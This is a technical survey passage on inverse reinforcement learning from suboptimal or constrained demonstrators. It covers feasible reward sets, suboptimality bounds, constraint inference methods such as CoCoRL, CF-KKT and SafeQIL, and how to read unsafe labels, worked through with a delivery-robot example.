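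One limit on the error depends on how close the demonstrators come to optimal behaviour. If a demonstrator's occupancy measure differs from the optimal one by a total of x, summed over all state-action pairs, the error is at most x + ε. If x is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the error is at most 0.15. This limit holds because the demonstrator is within ε of the best return under every remaining reward, and switching from their visits to the optimal ones changes the return by at most x, since no reward exceeds 1. The result also holds for mixtures of demonstrators, with their bounds averaged in the same proportions.

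The other limit does not need anybody to be close to optimal. Take any wrong reward, meaning one under which the optimal policy falls more than δ short. Suppose we can find a demonstrator k and a reference reward, under which the optimal policy really is optimal, such that

- under the reference reward, k's shortfall is at most ε_k and at least ε_k − δ;
- the optimal policy's lead over k is larger under the wrong reward than under the reference reward.

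If this is possible for every wrong reward, the error is at most δ. In the proof, k's shortfall under the wrong reward is the sum of three amounts: the optimal policy's shortfall, the growth in its lead over k, and k's shortfall under the reference reward. The first is more than δ, the second is positive, and the third is at least ε_k − δ. The total therefore exceeds ε_k, so k's bound rules out the wrong reward.

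We can apply this calculation to the two operators above. At h = −3, policy A is best and C falls short by 0.1, so this reward is wrong. We use h = −1.25 as the reference, where C leads B by exactly the 0.4 that the reckless operator declared. At h = −3 the lead is 1.1, which is 0.7 more. B's shortfall is therefore 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.2, three times the declared amount. The cautious operator's bound rules out values of h above −0.25 in the same way, with h = −0.5 as the reference.

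A finite number of demonstrators can be enough to meet this condition, but we can't check it in advance because it refers to the optimal policy, which we are trying to find. Even when the error is zero, not every remaining reward is useful, because the constant reward always stays in the set. We therefore still need a rule for picking one reward.

### Comparison with maximum entropy

The usual alternative to these constraints is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. It applies the earlier exponential choice rule, with reliability β, to each action a demonstrator takes and finds the reward that makes the observed actions most probable. Because it fits one reward to all the data, that reward can favor a common mistake as if it were a goal.

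Kim and colleagues show this with a choice between two actions, a₁ and a₂, where a₁ is the right one. Suppose one demonstrator takes a₁ 99% of the time, and two others always take a₂. If β = 1 for all three, the fitted reward for a₂ is about 0.7 higher than that for a₁. With a smaller β for the poor demonstrators, it takes more of them to make the fitted reward favor a₂, but enough of them always will. With declared bounds of 0.01 for the good demonstrator and 1 for each of the others, the feasible set doesn't depend on the number of poor demonstrators, because a bound of 1 excludes nothing in the paper's units.

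The larger test uses a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that move the agent to another cell. The optimal policy takes the correct action at every portal entrance. A demonstrator who doesn't know a portal acts as if it weren't there. In one setting, demonstrator k knows the first k portals, so the demonstrators improve with k and the twentieth is optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knows only one portal, so each correct action appears somewhere in the data but no demonstrator is close to optimal. Every demonstrator provides 100 runs of 40 steps and has a bound of 0.1. The table gives the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward over 20 random maps, scaled so that the largest possible shortfall is 1.

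| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The runs with one portal per demonstrator are more informative, because copying any single demonstrator would fail. Maximum entropy hardly improves, since at each portal 19 of the 20 demonstrators act as if it weren't there. The feasible-set method improves a lot, as the coverage theorem suggests.

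As with the minimum gaps earlier, 0.1 is large in these units, so the bounds exclude only very concentrated rewards. They still matter because the method picks the reward that maximises the demonstrators' average lead over a poor baseline policy. Without the bounds, the method would put all the reward on a single pair.

### A penalised loss for neural networks

In large problems there are too many states to give each one its own variables. Kim and colleagues therefore train one neural network to output r(s, a) and another to output v(s). Gradient descent cannot easily enforce thousands of hard constraints, so they turn the constraints into penalties and minimise the sum of three terms:

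- minus the demonstrators' average lead over the baseline policy;
- λ₁ × the average over demonstrators of max(0, starting value − return of k − ε_k)²;
- λ₂ × the average over recorded steps of max(0, r(s, a) + γ × expected v of the next state − v(s))².

The first term favors a reward that separates the demonstrators from the baseline. The second is zero when every demonstrator is within their bound, and the third is zero when the Bellman inequalities hold at the recorded steps.

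A penalty is weaker than a constraint because training can leave a violation in place if doing so increases the lead over the baseline by more than the penalty. With λ₁ = 1, a demonstrator who exceeds their bound by 0.1 adds at most 0.01 to the loss. The Bellman penalty also ignores state-action pairs that are missing from the data, so the starting value is no longer an upper bound for policies that use those pairs, and the theorems for the exact linear program do not apply.

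Kim and colleagues also describe a version with a single network that outputs −g(s, a) directly. When v is the optimal value function, −g(s, a) is called the advantage. By the identity derived earlier, a demonstrator's shortfall is the sum of g over their visits, so the loss does not need separate networks for r and v.

They tested this version on arithmetic questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The correct answer to each question is a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knows only one of the five tools and writes "unknown" in place of the others. After training on 2,000 questions, the model scored a correct chain and a copy with one wrong tool name for each of 200 new questions. The correct chain received the higher score 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. The average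 win rate was 0.702, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy and the 0.5 that random scores would give.

It is hard to tell how much of this difference comes from the suboptimality bounds. The baseline in this test writes the placeholder "unknown" at every step. Subtracting this baseline from the demonstrators' average gives correct tool names a positive weight and the placeholder a negative one before any constraint applies. Maximum entropy has no such baseline, and its input is mostly placeholders. The test also measures only how the model scores finished answers, and does not train a model to produce them.

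### Where the bounds come from

All of these results need somebody to supply the bounds. A bound that is too small can exclude the true reward, whereas one that is too large only weakens the constraint. Suppose the cautious operator in the robot example declares a bound of 0.05 when the true shortfall is 0.1. The inequality becomes h ≤ −1.5. No value of h satisfies both this and the reckless operator's h ≥ −1.25, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong.

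If the reckless operator had declared 0.6 instead of 0.4, the limit would have been h ≥ −1.75. The feasible interval would run from −1.75 to −1.5, excluding the true value of −1 without any warning. The robot would still choose C from the original four policies. But once E's route opens, a person with h = −1 prefers E, with a return of 0.75 against C's 0.7. No reward in the interval ranks E above C.

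With the normalisation in the 2026 paper, suboptimality bounds can never contradict each other, because a constant reward gives every demonstrator a shortfall of zero and so satisfies any bounds, however small. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with large values and lowering them while watching the penalties and the performance on validation data. This requires an independent way to tell good behaviour from bad.

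Poiani and colleagues derive bounds by using what is known about why an expert is suboptimal. Suppose the expert maximises the right reward but uses a discount factor γ′ instead of γ. With rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). For γ = 0.95 and γ′ = 0.94, this bound is about 6.7, a third of the largest possible shortfall of 20. For γ′ = 0.9, the bound is 20, so it excludes nothing. They give another formula for an expert whose behaviour is optimal for a slightly different environment. At γ = 0.95, that formula is informative only if less than roughly 1.3% of the probability differs between the two environments after every action.

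Their bound on the reward an expert loses, ε/(1 − γ), is too small when the expert's action probabilities differ from the optimal ones by a total of at most ε in each state. Suppose each correct action earns 1, while a mistake earns nothing and ends all further reward. At γ = 0.95, an expert who makes a mistake on 0.5% of steps has ε = 0.01 and loses about 1.8 in expected discounted reward, but the formula gives 0.2. Dividing by 1 − γ once more gives 4, which is a valid bound.

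Another approach is to estimate each demonstrator's skill from the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) does this by combining maximum entropy with a model of how demonstrators make mistakes. It needs no supplied bound, but the result depends on that model.

### Data that do not cover every state

The Bellman inequalities involve every action in every state, including actions the demonstrator never takes, because an alternative action's return depends on where that action leads. Poiani and colleagues assume the analyst can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Such sampling is usually impossible with a fixed set of recordings.

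The 2024 paper by Kim and colleagues estimates the feasible set from N recorded runs of one expert. It replaces the expert's visits and the transition probabilities with estimates from the data, then loosens the balance constraints to allow for sampling error. It also allows the starting value to exceed the expert's return by up to ε_g. Lowering ε_g brings the expert closer to optimal under the remaining rewards, but too low a value can leave only trivial rewards. In their simulations, the smaller of two ε_g values worked better.

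Their guarantee compares the expert with policies that visit no state-action pair more than B times as often as the expert does. With high probability, the expert's shortfall against these policies is at most

ε_g + (1 + B)γ^H + a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N,

where H is the length of the runs. The simulations used γ = 0.95 and H = 20. For B = 2, the middle term alone is then 1.08, on a scale where two returns can differ by at most 2, and recording more runs does not reduce it. With 10,000 runs of 100 steps, ten states and two actions, the last two terms add up to about 0.28 at a confidence of 85%.

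The guarantee does not cover policies that use actions the expert never took. The method sets the reward of those actions to zero, while the expert's own actions may have negative rewards. If an expert always takes a₁ and never a₂, a reward of −1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ satisfies the constraints even with unlimited data, although it makes the expert's choice the worse of the two. Kim and colleagues pick the reward that maximises the expert's margin over a random policy, which would avoid this particular reward.

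Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) prove in *Offline Inverse RL* that if recordings of an expert's behaviour leave out part of the environment, no number of further recordings of the same behaviour identifies the feasible set. They require the expert to be optimal only from the start of a run, so choices in states the expert never reaches don't matter, but the outcomes of untried actions still matter.

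They therefore estimate two other sets. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every environment consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those that do so in at least one. The true feasible set lies between these two sets, which are proven to be the tightest limits the data can provide. With a limited number of runs, their algorithm PIRLO shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer set so that the true set still lies between them with high probability.

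Suppose we have recordings of policies A, C and D, but know nothing about where B's route leads. B might deliver every time without entering a hazard. It would then return 1, and C would not be the best policy for any h, so the inner set is empty. B might also never deliver, so the outer set depends only on A and D and runs from −2 to 0. With recordings of B, the outer set would run from −2 to −0.25.

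If the reward has a separate number for every state-action pair, the inner set is never empty, because a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others makes the expert optimal in any environment. But this reward only describes what the expert did, and Lazzati and colleagues show that the other rewards in the inner set have a similar limitation when all the data come from the expert. In every state the expert reaches, the expert's action must have at least as high an immediate reward as any other action. Such a reward cannot represent a robot giving up something now to gain more later, for example by stopping to charge its battery. If we also know where one other action leads, and it leads somewhere different from the expert's action, then that action can have a higher immediate reward than the expert's.

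One could instead assume that untried behaviour is bad. The 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues includes this as an optional constraint, which requires g(s, a) to be at least a margin δ for every pair no demonstrator visited. A policy that spends a share m of its visits on such pairs then falls short of the best return by at least δm minus the smallest declared bound. This narrows the feasible set without any new evidence about the reward. For the robot, the constraint would count against policy E only because E's route was closed when the operators gave their demonstrations.

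## Reading demonstrations made under a safety limit

A person with h = −0.1 operates the delivery robot at a site that allows at most 0.1 hazard steps per run on average. They would prefer policy B, which returns 0.85, but B averages 0.5 hazard steps, so they use C, which returns 0.79 and is exactly at the limit. An analyst who does not know about the limit treats C as the best of the four policies and infers −2 ≤ h ≤ −0.25, which excludes the true value. The analyst cannot detect the error from the data, because a person with h = −1 and no limit would have operated the robot in the same way.

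The operator here is a constrained demonstrator, who maximises reward only among policies within a safety budget. Their choice gives one inequality for each alternative within the budget and none for the others. B and D exceed the budget, so the analyst can compare C only with A, which again gives h ≥ −2. The upper limit of −0.25 came from comparing C with B, so it no longer holds. The demonstration does not even show that the operator dislikes hazards, since the budget alone would rule out B and D.

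No permitted mixture does better than C in this case. A robot that follows B in one run out of five and A in the others averages 0.1 hazard steps, which is within the budget, but it averages only 0.66 deliveries, compared with 0.8 for C.

### A multiplier for the limit

In a larger problem nobody can list the permitted policies, so we again replace the list with a value function. The budget requires one extra unknown, a multiplier λ ≥ 0. If the cost c and the budget b are known, a demonstrator who keeps within the budget is optimal among the permitted policies exactly when some v and some λ ≥ 0 satisfy two conditions:

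1. v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ × (expected v of the next state), for every state s and action a;
2. expected v of the starting state + λb = the demonstrator's return.

Condition 1 consists of the Bellman inequalities for the reward r − λc. The starting value is therefore at least the return of π minus λ times the cost of π, for every policy π. A permitted policy costs at most b, so

return of π ≤ starting value + λ × (cost of π) ≤ starting value + λb.

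By condition 2, the right-hand side equals the demonstrator's return, so no permitted policy has a higher return. The converse follows from linear-programming duality, because the budget is an additional constraint in the linear program over occupancy measures and λ is its dual variable.

If π is the demonstrator's own policy, the two ends of this chain are equal, so both inequalities must be equalities. The left equality means that the demonstrator is optimal for the reward r − λc among all policies, permitted or not. The right equality means that λ × (b − the demonstrator's cost) = 0, which is called complementary slackness, so λ can be positive only if the demonstrator uses the whole budget.

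For the robot, subtracting λ for each hazard step replaces h with h − λ. C is the best of the four policies when h − λ is between −2 and −0.25. Some λ ≥ 0 satisfies this exactly when h ≥ −2, which is the same answer as before. For the operator with h = −0.1, any λ from 0.15 to 1.9 works.

The safety limit adds one term, λc(s, a), to the earlier formula for the rewards that fit a demonstration. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for several budgets. Each budget that the demonstrator uses up adds its own cost function times its own multiplier, and the other budgets add nothing.

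### When the demonstrator leaves part of the budget unused

Suppose the site allows 0.15 hazard steps and the operator still follows C, which averages 0.1. Complementary slackness makes λ zero, so C must be the best of all four policies under the operator's own reward, and h ≤ −0.25 holds again. C must be at least as good as B even though B breaks the limit, because an operator who can randomise could follow B in one run out of eight and C in the others, which averages exactly 0.15 hazard steps. C is at least as good as this mixture only if it is at least as good as B.

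An operator who must commit to one of the four policies cannot use the mixture, so for them only h ≥ −2 remains. Mixing also doesn't help if the limit applies to each run instead of the average across runs.

The inference changes abruptly once the operator leaves any of the budget unused. With a budget of 0.1, the demonstration sets no upper bound on h, but with a budget of 0.101 it implies h ≤ −0.25. The jump comes from assuming that the operator is exactly optimal. If their return may fall short of the best permitted return by ε, and they leave s hazard steps of the budget unused, the bound becomes h ≤ −0.25 + ε/s. For ε = 0.01, leaving 0.05 unused gives h ≤ −0.05, but leaving 0.01 unused gives only h ≤ 0.75. A small unused part of the budget is therefore weak evidence about h, particularly when the analyst has estimated the operator's hazard steps from a few runs.

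Some mistakes about the budget do more harm than others. An analyst who assumes a limit of 0.15 when it is 0.1 again concludes that h ≤ −0.25, which excludes the true value of −0.1. An analyst who assumes a limit of 0.1 when there is none only gets a wider interval.

A looser limit can reveal more even when it binds. With a budget of 0.3, the operator with h = −0.1 does best by tossing a coin before each run to choose between B and C, which gives an average of 0.85 deliveries and 0.3 hazard steps. The operator could have always chosen C, so using the extra allowance implies that h ≥ −0.25.

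### Why a learned penalty does not replace the limit

A robot can exceed the budget if it maximises a penalised reward r − λc learned by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores the budget. The coin toss between B and C is optimal for this reward only if the two policies tie, which requires h − λ = −0.25 and gives each a return of 0.775. The planner may then choose B in every run and incur 0.5 hazard steps against a budget of 0.3.

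Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that for some constrained problems, every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could infer has an unsafe optimal policy. A budget can make randomising necessary, whereas a problem without a budget always has an optimal policy that never randomises. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the problem disappears if the objective includes a term that makes the best policy unique, such as a bonus for choosing actions at random. Optimising the penalised reward then reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, as long as the environment and budget stay the same.

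A penalty also does not carry over from one person to another. Suppose a second operator, with h = −0.2, works under the same budget of 0.3. This operator also tosses a coin between B and C, but the penalty that makes this optimal is 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the first operator. Lindner and colleagues prove that there may be no single penalty that explains both people's behaviour, even if the analyst knows both rewards.

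### Which unknowns keep the problem linear

When the cost and the budget are known, the unknowns r, v and λ are multiplied only by known numbers, so a linear program can find all three. When the cost is also unknown, the term λc(s, a) is a product of two unknowns and is no longer linear.

With one demonstrator, we could treat this product as a single unknown and stay linear, but then we couldn't separate it from the reward. If the reward and the cost are both completely unknown, any reward fits any demonstration. We can take the cost to be the reward plus a constant that makes it non-negative, and set the budget to the demonstrator's total cost. No permitted policy then has a higher return than the demonstrator's. For instance, an operator who follows A might value deliveries and hazard steps at 1 each and have a cap of 0.6 on their sum.

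When several demonstrators share one unknown cost c, each has their own multiplier, so the products λ₁c, λ₂c and so on must all contain the same c. Renaming each product as a single unknown then no longer makes the problem linear. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) instead optimises alternately over different groups of unknowns, which can stop at a suboptimal solution. The method minimises the amount by which the demonstrations violate the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are general optimality conditions for constrained problems and include the two conditions above as a special case.

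When a few parameters describe the limit, a mixed-integer program can sometimes find an exact solution. It uses a binary variable for each constraint at each step to indicate whether its multiplier is zero or the constraint is at its limit.

### What carries over to a new limit

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the loss of information with a single state and two actions. The rewards are 0 for a₁ and 2 for a₂, and the expert also receives a bonus for choosing at random. The expert would normally take a₂ 88% of the time, but a safety rule caps this at 75%. An analyst who ignores the rule would infer from the three-to-one odds that the rewards differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. With the rule taken into account, the odds show only that the difference is at least that large.

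This matters when the limit changes. If the site removes its rule, the operator with h = −0.1 wants the robot to switch from C to B, but a robot using any reward with h below −0.25 will keep following C. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for experts with a random-choice bonus of this kind, a learned reward is guaranteed to give the right policy under every new budget and every small change to the environment only if the evidence determines the reward up to an added constant.

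They also give a sufficient condition that an analyst can check when the environment is known. No combination of the reward's features, except the one with all weights zero, may equal a combination of the cost functions and terms of the form v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state). The robot example fails this condition because hazard steps are both a reward feature and the cost, so h and λ cannot be separated using the data. A budget on something the reward does not depend on, such as noise, might meet the condition.

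### Inferring an unknown limit from a known reward

Sometimes the reward is known but the limit is not. If the operator is known to have h = −0.1 and follows C, then B must break the limit, because B earns more and they would otherwise have used it. In general, any policy that earns more than an optimal constrained demonstrator does must break the limit. A and D earn less than C, so the demonstration provides no evidence about whether they are permitted.

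If we also know that the limit applies to hazard steps, it is at least 0.1 and below 0.5. If the operator can randomise, the limit is exactly 0.1, because mixing even a little of B into C would earn more.

The rule fails if the demonstrator is not optimal. Suppose an operator with h = −0.5 follows D out of habit, for a return of 0.7, although C is allowed and returns 0.75. The rule then implies that C breaks the limit, even though C spends half as much time in the hazardous area as D. With a declared suboptimality bound of 0.05 or more, the rule would not have classified C as forbidden.

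*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) uses an early version of this inference. It starts from a known reward and adds forbidden states, actions or features one at a time, choosing each one to make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The best candidates are places that the demonstrators never visited but that a person maximising the reward would visit often. Scobee and Sastry tested the method in simulation and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), which describes a system for controlling robots from language instructions, applies the inference more directly. It simulates random control inputs and treats every run that scores better than the demonstration on the task objective as a violation.

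If a run earns more reward than the demonstration, we can infer only that it violates the limit somewhere. If the run crosses ten cells and one of them is forbidden, the demonstration does not reveal which one, and a method that marks all ten wrongly forbids nine safe ones. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) describes a related problem with learners that receive a bonus for randomness. Such a learner visits every reachable state with some probability, so the constraint that best separates it from the expert forbids every state the expert did not visit, including safe states the expert had no reason to visit.

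Even ideal constraint learning forbids more than the failures themselves. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, describe a proof by Qadri and colleagues that it recovers the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a robot sliding towards a staircase too fast to stop is already in one of these states, even though it has not fallen. This is the right set for that robot to avoid, but a robot with better brakes could safely enter some of these states, so a limit learned on one machine may be wrong for another.

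Yang and Sibai assume a known reference controller instead of a known reward, and attribute the expert's departures from that controller to safety. If the expert departs from it for some other reason, the learned limit becomes too strict.

### Several tasks with one shared limit

Suppose the operator with h = −0.1, who never randomises, followed C in the delivery task, and the learned constraint forbids A, B and D. Their next task is to photograph the hazardous area, where each hazard step earns 1 and deliveries earn nothing. They follow D, which takes 0.2 hazard steps, rather than B, which takes 0.5. This shows that D is permitted and that the learned constraint was too strict. B remains forbidden because it would have earned more than the chosen policy in both tasks.

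The 2023 paper by Kim and colleagues applies this idea to demonstrations of several tasks with known rewards, a common environment and a common unknown cost. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. For each task, train a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping within the current constraint.
2. Choose a new constraint that assigns high cost to the policies trained so far and low cost to the demonstrations, adding up over all tasks.

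Each task has its own multiplier, so the impossibility result for a single shared penalty does not apply.

For a single task, at least one of the constraints found over the rounds provably leads to a policy that earns at least as much as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero with more rounds. The guarantee does not require the constraint to be correct. The expert must be safe but need not be optimal.

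Recovering the cost function itself takes far more demonstrators. The paper's sufficient condition requires as many optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, all exactly at the limit and none a mixture of the others. Under this condition, a grid with 2,000 pairs would need 2,000 tasks. The paper states that the cost is then unique up to scale, but this cannot be quite right. All occupancy measures have the same total, so adding the same amount to every pair's cost changes every policy's cost equally, and comparing demonstrators cannot reveal that amount.

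Kim and colleagues therefore aim for good behaviour on new tasks drawn from the same distribution as the old ones. The number of tasks their proof requires grows with the square of the run length and the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints. The result bounds the average violation over new tasks, so the violation on a particular new task could still be large.

The main experiment uses a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot can walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall incurs a cost of 1. Given demonstrations of ten routes, the method matched the experts' reward and safety on all ten after one round, and after more rounds it recovered approximately the whole maze. A network trained on one route produced false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs, either by averaging or by taking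 the maximum, also failed. The ten routes were also the test tasks, so the experiment does not test the guarantee for new tasks.

### Mixtures of safe demonstrations

Demonstrators' rewards are often unknown. Drivers at a junction, for example, have different destinations and preferred speeds, but they follow the same rules of the road. CoCoRL (Lindner et al.) assumes only that every demonstration is safe. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so the expected cost of a mixture of demonstrated policies is a weighted average of their expected costs. If every policy is within the safety limit, the mixture is too.

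The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the feature counts of each demonstration and treat them as a point.
2. Find the convex hull of the points, which is the set of all their mixtures. Its faces are linear inequalities, and each one serves as a cost function with a budget.
3. Give these budgets and a new reward to an ordinary constrained planner.

If operators have shown A, C and D, the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.6, 0), (0.8, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2). B lies outside it. E, at (0.95, 0.2), has as many hazard steps as D but is also outside, because no demonstrator made that many deliveries. A policy with 0.8 deliveries and no hazard steps would be outside too.

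The method excludes these policies because it assumes so little. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the hull, there is some combination of rewards and limits under which every demonstration is optimal and that policy is unsafe. Additional knowledge lets the analyst permit more policies. For example, if the analyst knows that the limit depends only on hazard steps, the hull becomes the interval from 0 to 0.2, which includes E. But if the features omit something the limit depends on, the guarantee no longer holds.

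If the demonstrators are optimal for varied linear rewards, they eventually reach all the corners of the true safe set that matter, and CoCoRL finds the best permitted policy for new rewards of the same kind. But the number of corners can be very large, and with 10 limits and 10 features, the bound in the proof is on the order of 100,000.

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning in 10 × 10 grids that limited how often the agent could visit 10 of the cells. CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, and their returns approached the best safe return as demonstrations were added. None of the other three methods learned safe policies, although one was given the demonstrators' rewards. Copying whichever demonstration scored best on the new reward worked as well as CoCoRL in the original grid, but became unsafe when actions moved the agent differently.

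In a driving simulator, the methods learned from cars turning left or right at a junction and then had to drive straight on. CoCoRL remained safe, but it needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high return. When its planner found no policy inside the hull, the car defaulted to waiting at the junction, which earned nothing. The policies learned by inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes but did not keep to speed limits or safe distances.

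Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to mixtures of old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. Their method can permit behaviour that nobody demonstrated, but it requires known rewards and a reasonable set of candidate constraints.

### Learning a limit without unsafe data

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that learns limits from safe demonstrations alone, even when the environment's dynamics are unknown. It assumes a known, differentiable reward and optimal demonstrators who obey the limit at every step. CF-KKT first learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations. It then varies the demonstrator's actions slightly over a short stretch of a run, simulates the result in the model, and keeps the variations that earn more reward than the original.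 It uses these as artificial examples of violations, so no robot has to act unsafely to produce them.

A variation could earn more over a few steps by leaving the robot in a bad position, so the score includes an estimate of the reward still obtainable from the last state. Zhang and colleagues prove that a variation scoring higher than the demonstration must include a violation during those steps, provided that the estimate is the best safe return from the last state and that the model and the demonstrator are perfect. Without a violation, the demonstrator could have made the same change, continued safely and earned more.

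The proof shows only that at least one step in the stretch breaks the limit. But in training, Zhang and colleagues raise the average predicted violation over the whole stretch, because they found that many of its steps were unsafe. A second part of the training objective applies the KKT conditions to the demonstrations one step at a time, because applying them to whole runs made training numerically unstable.

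In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas (the area in both divided by the area in either) averaged 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received data from possibly unsafe policies. A robot that planned its path with the learned limits was in violation 4% to 9% of the time with CF-KKT and 14% to 21% with ICSDICE. Even with the true limits, the rate was up to 6% because the robot sometimes cut corners.

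On five simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT had 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than ICSDICE, but it earned less reward on three of the five. When the form of the limit was known except for one number, a mixed-integer program estimated that number from a single demonstration. The true limit was −3, and the program estimated −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another. The second robot's demonstration fitted the KKT conditions less well, so the error may have occurred because the demonstrator was not quite optimal.

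### Staying close to the demonstrations

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm that learns from demonstrations without trying to recover the limit. SafeQIL observes the task reward but not the safety costs. A classifier estimates how likely a state is to belong to the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, SafeQIL replaces the task reward with a penalty and pushes down an action's estimated value if it exceeds that of a similar demonstrated step. A high task reward alone therefore cannot easily give an unfamiliar route a high estimated value, but actions that lead back to familiar states keep some value.

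For each of four simulated tasks, 40 human demonstrations were recorded, none of which incurred any safety cost. The table compares SafeQIL with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that maximises reward without regard to cost. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Cost, soft actor-critic | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 49.2 | 34.2 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
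| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 29.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 70.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 57.2 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL's costs are 30% to 92% lower than soft actor-critic's but far above the human's cost of zero, and its reward is negative on the last two tasks. In the circling task, an older method that infers an explicit constraint reached a cost of 5.5 with almost the same reward as SafeQIL. The cap on values did not reduce the average cost in testing. On the goal task, the average cost was 34.2 with the cap and 29.0 without it, though it varied much more between training runs without the cap. SafeQIL also learns by acting in the environment, so it can incur safety costs during training.

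### Shared limits and different preferences

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers both the demonstrators' preferences and the forbidden states. The method, MOCI, assumes that the demonstrators fall into a known number of types, each with its own linear reward, and that the same states are forbidden to everyone. It alternates between estimating which type produced each demonstration and fitting a reward to each type. It also adds unvisited states to the forbidden set one at a time, as long as each addition makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable. Because it considers only unvisited states, MOCI cannot identify a forbidden state that any demonstrator entered, even once by accident.

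On a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI recovered the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single type of demonstrator. If forbidden states count as 1 and the others as 0, an error of 0.027 corresponds to less than one wrong cell out of 25. Shah and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to modelling different preferences, but their comparison gives little support for this. When they set MOCI to assume one type instead of the correct two, the average error over 50 datasets was 0.0267 instead of 0.0233, a small difference compared with the variation between datasets. Most of the advantage over the earlier methods must come from something other than modelling different preferences.

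MOCI also marked as forbidden some safe cells that neither type had a reason to enter. This happened more often when the authors enlarged the grid but kept the number of demonstrations at 20, because the demonstrations then covered a smaller share of the cells.

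## Using examples of unsafe behaviour

If an operator follows C at a site with a limit on hazard steps, the limit must be at least 0.1. If we don't know the operator's reward, we can't tell how much higher the limit is. A policy labelled unsafe can give us an upper bound, but only if we know what the label means. Suppose a safety officer labels A and C safe and D unsafe. These labels could mean any of three things.

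| Meaning of "unsafe" | Constraint | Result for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Every safe policy is better than this one | w · (μ(safe) − μ(unsafe)) ≥ 0 for every safe policy | h ≤ −1 |
| Its expected safety cost exceeds the budget b | cost of every safe policy ≤ b < cost of the unsafe one | 0.1 ≤ b < 0.2 |
| At least one step in the run was unsafe | step 1 is unsafe, or step 2 is unsafe, or … | at least one place on the route is forbidden |

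### "Unsafe" as worse than every safe policy

If every safe policy is better than D, then A is at least as good as D, so −0.2 − 0.2h ≥ 0 and h ≤ −1. Comparing C with D gives only h ≤ 0, which already follows from h ≤ −1. Combining h ≤ −1 with the earlier judgement that C is at least as good as A gives −2 ≤ h ≤ −1.

This meaning fits an officer who weighs hazards against deliveries and calls the policies at the bottom of the list "unsafe". It is a strong assumption because it also applies to safe policies that achieve nothing. A robot that stays parked makes no deliveries and meets no hazards, so the officer would surely call it safe. But ranking it above D requires 0 ≥ 0.8 + 0.2h, or h ≤ −4, which contradicts h ≥ −2. Adding a safe but useless policy to the examples is therefore a good way to test this meaning.

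A weaker assumption is that the best safe policy beats the unsafe one. If we know that C is the best safe policy, the label gives only h ≤ 0. If we don't know which safe policy is best, the constraint becomes "A beats D or C beats D". In problems with more features, the rewards that satisfy this constraint may not form a convex set.

### "Unsafe" as over budget

If the safety cost is the number of hazard steps, C's label implies that the budget is at least 0.1, and D's implies that it is below 0.2. E also averages 0.2 hazard steps, so it exceeds the budget too, although nobody has labelled it. The labels provide no information about h, because an officer with h = −0.1 and one with h = −3 would label the policies the same way if they enforced the same rule.

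Mild violations bound the budget more tightly than severe ones. If the officer had labelled B unsafe instead of D, we would know only that the budget is between 0.1 and 0.5.

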